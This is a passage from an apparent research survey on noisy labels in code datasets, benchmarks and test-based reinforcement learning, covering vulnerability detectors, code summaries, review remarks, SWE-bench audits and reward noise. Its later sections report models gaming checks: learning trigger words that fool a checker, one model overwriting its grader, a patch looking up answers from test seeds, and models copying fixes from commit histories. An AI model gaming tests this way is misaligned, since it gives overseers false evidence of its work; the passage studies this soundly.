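The last column of the table doesn't depend on the class ratio, but it still falls from 30.9% to 3.2%. Copied functions can explain some of this drop. If the model had found every copied function in Big-Vul, removing them would have lowered the 30.9% to about 21%. The rest must come from the labels, the time order and other differences between the datasets, such as their projects. The paper did not change these one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

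Training on PrimeVul recovered only 7 of the 28 percentage points lost, so the mismatch between the two labelling rules does not fully explain the loss either.

Class imbalance during training doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers trained another model, UniXcoder, with up to 40 times the weight on vulnerable functions, F1 rose slightly, but the model still missed about 90% of those functions at the 0.5% limit.

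### What newer systems find

These scores are for small models from 2024 that saw one function at a time. Newer models also do badly on this kind of test. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They showed the models vulnerable functions and their repaired versions separately. On PrimeVul, the models judged both versions correctly in only 7 to 18% of pairs.

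F1 scores did not reveal these failures. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 (0.67), but it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs. Flagging everything would have given the same F1. Across all models and benchmarks, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86) and hardly at all with the share of pairs it classified correctly (0.16).

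The low pair scores are weak evidence about systems that can read and run a whole program, because a single function often lacks the information needed to judge it. The agent in Zhang and Chen's audit confirmed real defects in 20,510 functions by running the code, although it had the fixing commits as a hint.

AI systems also find flaws without such hints. Zhang and Chen cite 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Google found in 2024 with AI-generated test programs. They also cite a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which autonomous systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code and repaired 43. An F1 of 3% is therefore a past result for one model on one kind of test, and it can't be used to judge what AI can find in late 2026.

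### Whether corrections change the ranking

Researchers often use a benchmark only to choose between models, so inflated scores would matter less if every model's score were inflated. In Zhang and Chen's results, correcting the test labels did not change the order of the five detectors by F1 on DiverseVul. On Big-Vul, however, DeepDFA moved from third to first, and Devign overtook ReVeal.

The change at the top of the Big-Vul ranking is weak evidence that wrong test labels affect how models rank. Zhang and Chen used corrected validation labels to choose new thresholds for the three graph-based detectors, but kept the old thresholds for CodeT5 and LineVul. The graph-based detectors also skipped functions that their tools could not convert into graphs. CodeT5, LineVul and DeepDFA kept their order by AUROC, which needs no threshold, and were in the same order by F1 after retraining.

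Larger changes are possible when models differ in how far they have learned the labelling rule, as in the example with 1,000 functions. In a real case, simple text classifiers did better than specialised methods on the corrected bug reports of Wu and colleagues.

Changing the whole dataset can also reorder models. Among five models trained separately on Big-Vul and PrimeVul, StarCoder2 had the best F1 on Big-Vul and the worst on PrimeVul, but only 3.4 points separated first from last on PrimeVul. Such gaps are often too small to interpret. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's six benchmarks, only 3 of 36 differences between models ranked next to each other were larger than chance would explain.

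## Noise in comments, review remarks and commit messages paired with code

Some models summarise functions, describe commits or comment on proposed changes instead of classifying code. The label of each training example is then text that a developer wrote. In code search, the label is a query that the code should match. In clone detection, which looks for functions that do the same thing, each example is a pair of functions.

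An accurate text can still be a bad label. For example, the commit message "update readme.md" may be accurate but doesn't explain what changed. Removing such labels raised the reported score in some studies and more than halved it in another. Whether the score rises or falls depends mainly on how easily a model can predict the removed texts.

### How BLEU treats a poor reference text

Researchers usually score a generated text by its overlap with the reference, the text that the developer wrote. A common measure is BLEU-4. It uses p₁ to p₄, the shares of the generated text's one-word to four-word sequences that also occur in the reference:

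BLEU = b(p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)

The factor b penalises short texts. It is 1 if the generated text is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the word counts of the reference and the generated text. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Building on the Rock?*, give an example of a reference damaged by truncation. A developer's comment, "Returns the high-value for an item within a series", ran over two lines, and the Funcom dataset kept only the first line. The table shows the BLEU-4 scores of two possible summaries, with "high value" counted as two words.

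| Generated summary | Against the cut-off comment | Against the full comment |
|---|---|---|
| returns the high value | 100 | 22 |
| returns the high value for an item within a series | 26 | 100 |

With the damaged reference, the complete summary loses three quarters of its score and the broken one gets a perfect score. Shi and colleagues also cite a study with 226 human raters in which gains of less than 2 points in overlap scores did not reliably indicate better summaries.

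Let w be the share of noisy references in a test set, Sₙ a model's average score on them and S_c its average score on the rest. Removing the noisy references changes the overall score by

w(S_c − Sₙ).

Suppose w is 20% and the model scores 15 on the clean references. Removing the noisy references changes its overall score without any change to the model. If the noisy references are bot messages on which it scores 90, the overall score falls from 30 to 15. If they are remarks that nobody could predict and it scores 2 on them, the overall score rises from 12.4 to 15.

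### Commit messages that are too easy to predict

In *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018) examined a neural model that turned code changes into one-line messages. Its dataset contained 32,000 commits from popular Java projects, and about 16% of the messages came from bots or described repetitive, trivial changes. After the researchers deleted these and retrained the model, its BLEU score fell from 31.92 to 14.19.

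The drop is larger than a simple average of message scores could produce. Even a perfect score on the deleted messages, averaged with 14.19 on the rest, would give only about 28. But the study calculated BLEU on the pooled word sequences of all messages, so long messages count more than short ones, and a long bot message reproduced word for word adds many matches. Retraining on fewer examples may also have lowered the score.

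Near-copies in the training data also helped the neural model. Two raters judged 71 of 200 messages it generated to be good, and for 70 of these, the training data contained a nearly identical message. Liu and colleagues therefore built NNGen, which finds the most similar change in the training data and copies its message. NNGen's BLEU was 21% higher than the neural model's, and it also scored higher on the cleaned data. It ran in under a minute on an ordinary processor, while the neural model needed at least a day on a graphics card.

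When removing trivial commit messages lowers a model's score, the lower score is the better estimate of how well the model describes a new change. A replication, *Generating Commit Messages from Git Diffs*, matched the original result on the same data, but performance dropped significantly under stricter preprocessing. *CommitBench* (Schall and Czinczoll, 2024) lists other faults in earlier datasets, including duplicates, small samples and poorly selected commits, and introduces a larger, filtered dataset.

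### Code summaries with damaged text

Datasets for code summarisation usually take the first sentence of the comment above a function as the function's summary. Shi and colleagues had nine people sort 1,600 code-comment pairs from four datasets, and they found 12 types of noise. Some of the noise came from careless processing. One summary reads "p builds the jaspic application context p" because a script removed the brackets of an HTML tag but left the letter "p". Other comments were already poor before processing, such as "description of the method" above a method that opens a file.

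The cleaning tool CAT uses the original source to repair damaged sentences and deletes pairs it cannot repair. Each of its rules had an F1 above 0.9 on labelled noise that had not been used to write the rules.

To measure the effect on models, they trained three summarisers on the original and the cleaned data and tested all of them on cleaned data. NNGen copies the nearest example, NCS is a neural network, and Rencos combines both approaches. The last three columns show BLEU-4 before and after cleaning the training data.

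| Dataset | Noisy pairs | Most common noise | NNGen | NCS | Rencos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funcom | 65.8% | Auto-generated code | 10.05 → 11.20 | 6.42 → 7.64 | 6.43 → 7.44 |
| TLC | 41.9% | Overlong sentences | 20.74 → 35.19 | 27.09 → 31.38 | 29.19 → 37.00 |
| CSN (Java) | 37.2% | Leftover tags and links | 3.42 → 4.96 | 3.02 → 3.87 | 2.64 → 4.56 |
| PCSD | 31.2% | Cut-off sentences | 10.45 → 14.00 | 11.36 → 16.48 | 12.93 → 16.10 |

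The average gains from cleaning are 40% for NNGen, 27% for NCS and 35% for Rencos. The paper reports 27%, 21% and 24% because it divides each gain by the score after cleaning instead of the score before.

Because the test set was the same for both versions, the gains come from the training data. Training on random subsets as small as the cleaned data gave lower scores than training on the full data in 11 of 12 cases, so the smaller size doesn't explain the gains. The exception is NNGen on TLC, which scored 27.51 with a random subset and 20.74 with the full data. NNGen copies examples and should not improve so much when it has fewer to copy, so the largest gain in the table is doubtful.

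Part of the improvement also comes only from formatting. The same rules cleaned the training and test data, so a model that no longer writes stray tags matches the references better. In one example from Shi and colleagues, two leftover "em" tags cut the BLEU score of an otherwise perfect summary to 53. Cleaner text helps readers, but the model may describe the code no more accurately than before.

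Funcom has the most noise, but cleaning it improved the models only a little. Shi and colleagues suggest that its many auto-generated functions had offered an "easy gain" that disappeared with cleaning. That would lower scores on a cleaned test set for models trained on either the original or the cleaned data, so it cannot explain the small difference between them. A likelier reason is that these examples do little harm in training, since a summary like "Test the constructor" for a method called `testConstructor` is uninformative but correct.

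CAT's rules cannot detect a comment that no longer fits its code. For example, one TLC comment reads "read information object and return pointer", although the method returns nothing. Vitale, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Datasets for Code Summarization*, tried to remove such mismatches with SIDE, a measure of how well a summary fits its code. They trained models on differently filtered versions of TLC and Funcom and tested them on three manually curated sets of summaries. Halving the training data made no significant difference, whether they selected examples with SIDE or at random. They concluded that many examples in the datasets contribute nothing, and that researchers should look for qualities other than the fit between comment and code.

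### Comments used as search queries

Companies rarely publish developers' code search queries, so researchers train search models on comments instead. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Building High-quality Training Datasets for Neural Code Search*, examined 394,471 comments from the Java part of CodeSearchNet. More than a third had features that rarely appear in real queries, such as links, HTML tags or questions to colleagues.

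Rules catch most of these, but they miss comments like "Use of this property requires Java 6", a normal English sentence that few people would search for. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second filter. They trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct question titles from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The network reconstructs comments poorly when they are unlike these titles, so the filter splits the comments into two groups by reconstruction error and discards the group with the larger errors.

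Training on the filtered data raised the mean reciprocal rank of DeepCS, a neural search model, by 19.2% on average. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, so a first correct result in second place counts as 0.5. The three test sets were labelled by hand and were not filtered, so this gain is stronger evidence of a better model than a gain on data cleaned by the same rules. The gain may be smaller for developers whose queries don't resemble Stack Overflow titles.

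### Review remarks that ask for nothing

In a code review, colleagues comment on a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. The CodeReviewer dataset pairs 117,739 changes with such comments for training. In one example, a developer adds a line that sets a flag, and the reviewer asks, "Why do we have this flag?" The question is reasonable in a conversation, but the reviewer isn't requesting any improvement to the code.

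Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, read 270 review remarks from a dataset that its builders had already filtered with rules and a classifier, and found that only 64% clearly asked for a change. They then used GPT-3.5 to classify every remark in the dataset as valid or not. In the sample of 270, 85% of the remarks it accepted were valid, but it rejected 63% of the valid ones.

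They fine-tuned a model, also called CodeReviewer, separately on all the data, on the accepted remarks, and on a random sample the same size as the set of accepted remarks. The table shows BLEU-4 scores on the whole test set and on 726 test remarks that people had labelled valid or noisy.

| Training data | Examples | All test remarks | Valid remarks | Noisy remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 117,739 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 5.41 |
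| Random sample | 39,625 | 5.63 | 6.20 | 5.43 |
| Accepted by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.04 | 6.97 | 5.02 |

Filtering raised the score on valid remarks by 13% and lowered it on noisy ones by 7%. The gain was only 5% on the whole test set, so including noisy references made much of the improvement on valid remarks harder to see. As with Vitale's summaries, a random third of the data was about as useful as all of it.

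A gain of 0.8 BLEU points would be weak evidence by itself. Two of the researchers also rated the generated remarks for 100 changes, though nobody rated whether the remarks were correct. The average rating rose from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5 for information and from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3 for relevance. Some of the rise in the information rating was to be expected, because that scale gives low marks to remarks that only ask questions, which the filter was designed to remove.

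Other remarks are useful but impossible to derive from the model's input. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, had two people check 383 pairs from the same dataset. They judged 184 (48%) unsuitable for training:

| Problem | Pairs | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| No action requested | 98 | A question or an acknowledgement |
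| Context missing | 61 | A remark about code outside the visible change |
| Unclear meaning | 25 | An incomplete or vague sentence |

A third of the unsuitable pairs therefore lack context. A model trained on them learns to produce remarks without the information those remarks depend on. Vulnerability detectors have the same problem when a function's label depends on callers that are missing from the input. Deleting the pairs that lack context removes some of the most informed remarks, but showing the model more of the program could make those pairs usable.

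Filters also had trouble recognising unsuitable pairs. Centellas-Claros and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini with several prompts, including one that described their categories. On their own sample, the best F1 for suitable remarks was 0.65, below the 0.68 that accepting every remark would have given. Stricter settings could still produce a small, fairly clean set. One accepted only 45 remarks, of which 87% were suitable. Both models are old, so newer ones may well do better.

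### Function pairs wrongly labelled as clones

BigCloneBench is a large collection of Java functions for testing how many known clones a tool finds. Its builders searched for functions that perform a given task, such as copying a file, and had people confirm the matches. Any two functions confirmed for the same task then automatically became a clone pair. But the two may share that step without doing the same thing overall, as when one copies a file while installing a program and the other while sending a backup to a server.

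In *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2022) checked a sample of BigCloneBench clone pairs whose code looks dissimilar, the pairs that matter most for detecting shared behaviour. They judged 86% not to be clones and called on researchers to stop training models on the dataset. Their larger audit, *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025), covered 406 pairs and found 93.9% mislabelled. Counting every pair the raters disagreed on as a true clone lowers the share to 84.4%. They also reviewed 179 papers that used the dataset and found 139 whose results on semantic clone detection may be invalid because of the wrong labels.

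A model can easily predict this noise because it only has to recognise the shared task, for instance from the library calls for copying files. It can therefore score highly even when almost all the labels are wrong. In *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*, Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022) found that CodeBERT's F1 dropped significantly on tasks absent from its training data, as we would expect if it had learned to recognise particular tasks.

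The class ratio inflates scores further. Answering "clone" for every pair gives an F1 of 98.4%, which means about 97% of the labelled pairs are clones. A detector with an F1 of 95% would score lower than this rule.

### Whether cleaning still matters for large models

Recent work on review remarks has moved from deleting bad examples to selecting good ones or rewriting bad ones. *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models* (2024) keeps only remarks that led to a code fix and fine-tunes large language models on them. A resulting fix is better evidence that a remark was useful than the remark's wording, although developers may ignore good advice.

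*Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) instead has a language model rewrite the remarks. A large model scored higher on BLEU when fine-tuned on the rewritten remarks than on the originals. This gain shows better training only if both models were scored against the same reference remarks, because remarks rewritten by one language model are more uniform than those of many reviewers and so easier to match. Rewriting can also make remarks sound artificial, and *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) describes a pipeline that tries to avoid this.

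These studies suggest that cleaning the training data can still help when a team fine-tunes a model to write review remarks. They are weak evidence about the strongest current models, which can review code from a prompt without fine-tuning. For those models, poor reference remarks mainly distort the evaluation scores. A generated remark that identifies a real bug gets almost no credit if the human reviewerraised a different point, such as a question about a flag.

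BLEU may also be too crude to show progress on this task. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam cite a comparison in which fine-tuned Llama 2 and CodeLlama models scored from 1.28 points below to 0.42 points above the much smaller CodeReviewer. At scores of around 6 out of 100, most generated remarks share little wording with the reference, whether or not they are useful.

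## Tests as labels in coding benchmarks and reinforcement learning

A programming task usually has many correct solutions, and comparing programs with one reference text, as BLEU does, gives most of them little credit. Code generation benchmarks instead run tests and count a program as correct if it passes. The test result serves as the label, which can be wrong because the tests are too strict and reject a correct program, or because they cover too few cases and accept an incorrect one.

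Both errors are common in the best-known benchmarks and make high scores hard to interpret. They also affect models trained on test results, although the damage depends more on the kind of error than on how often it occurs.

### How a test suite labels a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of an issue report and the project's code as it was before developers resolved the issue. The model writes a patch without seeing the tests. To count as correct, the patch must pass tests that failed on the old code and not break tests that passed.

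A task enters such a collection if the developers' fix passes the tests and the old code fails them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) that this check proves only that a passing patch exists. The tests may still reject other correct patches (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives).

Strict tests arise because developers write tests for their own change, without considering other solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from the code checker pylint. A user asked for pylint's diagram tool to read Python type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. That name isn't in the issue report, so a patch that handles type hints correctly but uses a different function name fails with an import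 error.

In an example from the mathematics library sympy, the task description covers one bug in the function `nthroot_mod`, which misses the root 0 in certain cases. The developers fixed three issues in the same change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

Limited tests leave part of the required behaviour unchecked. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's patch for a task from the data library pandas passed every test even though it ignored the `into=` argument.

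### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to remove unfair tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified. *RoboBugBench* (2026) notes that this review checked only whether tests reject valid patches, so it did not screen out tests too weak to catch incorrect ones.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out, as in the sympy task. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

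About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which seems to leave less than three points for further progress.

A model can score above that ceiling because models do pass some flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to Django adding this parameter around version 4.1, so the model was drawing on its training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

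Models with the same score can therefore differ in skill. If a model that scored 80.9% passed none of the 82 flawed problems, it solved 97% of the other 418. If it passed 31 of the flawed problems, it solved 89% of the others.

The 59.4% comes from problems that OpenAI selected because a model often failed them. A test that rejects correct patches makes failure more likely, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training, by auditing both easy and hard tasks. They found tests that rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved.

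The selection also makes the audit likely to miss tests that check too little. Such tests make a problem easier, so models solve it more often and it is less likely to be among the 138. If the reviewers were right, the benchmark has at least 82 flawed problems, but the audit gives almost no information about wrong patches that pass.

### Wrong patches that pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They added tests for code that the existing tests didn't reach, and wrote plausible but wrong patches to find further gaps. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the benchmark's problems. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

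Earlier estimates of how often wrong patches pass tests vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong and another in which 12.75% of all patches examined were wrong but passed. *RoboBugBench* cites an estimate that 29.6% of passing patches behave differently from the developers' fix.

A patch can behave differently from the reference fix without being wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) compared 873 passing patches from a training set with the reference fixes. About 61% behaved differently on some input, and 19% did so on an input that the issue described. A language model reviewed this second group and judged about 7% of all 873 patches to be wrong. Many of the other differences were harmless, such as changes in the order or format of the output.

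Stronger tests can also wrongly reject correct fixes. More than 60% of the repair tests that a language model wrote for Rajan rejected the developers' own fix. Running each new test on that fix exposes such mistakes, but a test can accept the developers' fix and still reject another correct one. The top agent's true success rate may therefore lie between 62.20% and 78.80%.

The number of thin test suites found also depends on the model used to search for them. On 49 problems from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan had models try to write patches that passed the tests without properly solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on about a fifth of the problems, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on more than half.

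### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. According to Scale Labs, human experts added context and requirements to vague issue reports instead of discarding them. The public part contains 731 tasks, and the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Agents that could run the code then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. A parallel review, with five experienced engineers for each task, found 249.

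| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, agent review | SWE-Bench Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Judged flawed or broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Score for passing every other task and none of these | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Best score reported | 80.9% | 80.3% | 80.3% |

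The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3%, is above this supposed ceiling. At that score, the model passed about 587 tasks and failed 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks that the agent review found, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers found.

Tests that check too little explain some of these passes. They were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. A model that passed all of these tasks and every sound one would score only 77% by the agent review's figures, or 75% by the engineers'. The best model scored higher, so it must also have passed tasks whose tests or instructions make it harder for a correct solution to pass.

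A model can pass a broken task because the tests often reject many correct patches but not all of them. The model may use the project's conventions to guess the name the tests expect, or it may remember the original fix. Some models also copied the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding solutions taken from the projects' commit histories.

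If the audit is right, a model can score above about 73% only by passing broken tasks, so a model at 80% may be no better at programming than one at 75%. Flawed tests cannot explain the whole rise in scores, because even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would account for at most 34 of the 57 points gained.

The audit probably missed some broken tasks. No one closely reviewed the other 445 tasks, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are rare when a test checks too little. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks would have helped estimate how many flaws the audit missed. Rajan reports that the benchmark's maintainers later repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Some of those may have had only minor faults, but with so many repaired or retired, 200 and 249 are probably low estimates.

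### What J predicts for training

Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning on test results, a model writes several programs for each task, and each program gets a reward, usually 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the rewarded programs. The tests act as training labels, but the examples are the model's own programs, which change as it learns.

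Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the programs written for the same task. Each program gets an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight programs pass, each passing program has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing program has an advantage of −0.58. Training shifts the model towards the passing programs and away from the failing ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the task contributes nothing to the model's training.

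The checker's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, base their analysis on the difference:

J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong programs equally often. It is the same factor, 1 − a − b, that shrinks the gap between the classes when a classifier is trained on noisy labels. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. If a quarter of the model's programs are correct, 40% of the rewards go to wrong programs, even though each correct program is far more likely to earn a reward than each wrong one.

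In the simplest version of the theory, the share p of wrong programs changes at the rate

dp/dt = −k (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where k is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. The model improves if J is above 0, drifts if J is 0 and gets worse if J is below 0. As long as J is positive, noise should slow the model down without changing where it ends up. With J at 0.5, training should take roughly twice as long.

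To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the rewards at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
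| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind, so it did not test whether noisy training eventually catches up. The theory predicts that catching up would be slow. The share of wrong programs eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect checker, where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t with a checker that rejects some correct programs.

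The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ also matters. If 12.8% of programs are correct at the start, the checker that errs only by rejecting correct programs would reward about 4% of all programs, and the one that errs only by accepting incorrect programs would reward 74%. Rewards vary less with the first checker, so σ is smaller and each reward counts for more. By the formula, the model should at first learn about 2.3 times as fast with that checker as with the second. The actual speedup is smaller with groups of eight, because many groups contain no rewarded program.

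### Errors redrawn at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much greater tolerance of label noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short exercises from the MBPP collection (Mostly Basic Python Problems), each with three tests. In the main experiment, each time the model attempted an exercise, the program decided at random, with probability p, whether to invert every test result for that group of answers. They then scored the model on 90 other exercises, using correct test results.

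Without noise, the model scored 89.0%, which is the average share of tests its answers passed, minus small penalties for bad formatting. With 5 to 20% of the groups inverted, the score stayed within 1 point of that. It fell by 2.0 points with 30% inverted, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

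Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At p = 0.2, the average update is 60% of its correct size and in the correct direction. The errors tend to cancel out because they are redrawn each time a problem is revisited.

Errors within a group did more harm than inverting the whole group because they changed which answers looked best. The best score was 0.900 without noise. With 10% noise, it fell to 0.891 when whole groups were inverted, 0.864 for single answers and 0.854 for single test results. The figures for single answers and single tests come from only two runs each.

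This tolerance for noise is surprising given the results of Rad and colleagues, whose model kept only 23 to 40% of the improvement from clean training at J = 0.3. With 30% of groups inverted, J is 0.4, and Qwen3 8B kept about 95%. One possible reason is that some of its training signal stayed clean, because an answer without a proper code block always received a penalty of 0.25. The untrained model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, so part of its large improvement may come from learning to finish in the right format.

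Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runs with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the trained model got worse after reaching its best score, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each judge was used in only one training run, but the result with the smaller judge shows that systematic errors can be more harmful than random ones.

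### Errors that repeat every time

Errors from real test suites recur. If no test covers an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists passes every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied these errors by training the same model twice on the same 250 MBPP exercises, once with rewards based on the original tests (about three per exercise) and once with rewards based on the extra tests in MBPP+ (about 105 per exercise).

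Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B in five runs of 400 steps for each version, and scored both versions with extra tests on 292 exercises that neither version had trained on. Zhang set the main comparison and a margin of 1.5 points in advance. The version with thorough tests led by only 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.75 points, half the margin.

During training, the model trained with thin tests collected 8.37 points more reward, but it showed no matching gain on new exercises. About 15% of its rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these failing programs and found that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the rest had failed because of faults in the extra tests or the test setup.

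| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B |
| Training exercises | 374 from MBPP | 250 from MBPP |
| Source of errors | Inverted test results | Gaps in the original tests |
| When errors change | On every visit to an exercise | Never |
| Direction | Both | Mostly wrong programs accepted |
| Loss on new exercises | Under 1 point up to 20% noise, 2.0 at 30% | 0.20 points |

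The two results are consistent, since both studies found small losses. But they need different explanations, because repeated errors cannot cancel out over time. Zhang's evidence suggests that the model never learned to exploit the gaps. The share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not grow during training, and untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Two other small models also showed no growth, even in runs of 800 steps, although the check on one of them could have missed a modest increase.

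GRPO also limits the harm from wrong programs that pass the tests. When a correct program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so training does not favour the wrong one. Of the groups with at least one passing program, only about 12% had passing programs that were all wrong.

Training improved the model by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in total, so a loss of 0.75 points, though small in absolute terms, would be a sizeable share of the gain. The study supports using stronger tests to measure progress correctly. But it covers only short exercises and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that thin tests are harmless for larger models or longer tasks.

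### Errors that a model learns to trigger

Repeated checker errors can do serious damage when a model can exploit them with the same trick on many tasks. In an arithmetic experiment in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), the checker accepted wrong answers that contained a certain trigger. The share of correct first answers fell to 0.6% with the trigger "python" and levelled off at 64.3% with the opening word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% after clean training. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model did not learn to use it.

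*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the paper behind this experiment, concludes that neither the error rate nor J predicts such outcomes well. J describes the checker only on the answers the model currently gives. If 1% of the wrong answers contain the trigger at the start of training and the checker makes no other errors, J is 0.99. Once the model puts the trigger in every answer, the checker accepts everything and J falls to 0.

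Gaps in MBPP's tests may be hard to exploit in this way because they differ from one exercise to the next. A coding agent that can change files can use more general tricks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it. The model learned to cheat in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Subtler tricks also reach training data, where Rajan found a passing patch that recognised the tests' random seeds and looked up the answers in a prewritten table.

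Across 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi found that the structure of the errors mattered more than their rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though they also lowered the final result when training time was limited. When a model could learn to trigger wrong acceptances, its progress stalled or collapsed. Repeated errors that it could not exploit had limited effects or gradually reduced accuracy. This explains how some researchers can call an imperfect checker good enough while others call noisy data destructive.

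The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no training studies on checkers for software agents.

### Correcting the tests in a training set

Zhang and colleagues published a study in November 2026 based on their audit of SWE-Gym. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each condition in the tests and marked those that might reject a correct patch. Coding agents then wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue report. The researchers counted a condition as an error only if it rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable.

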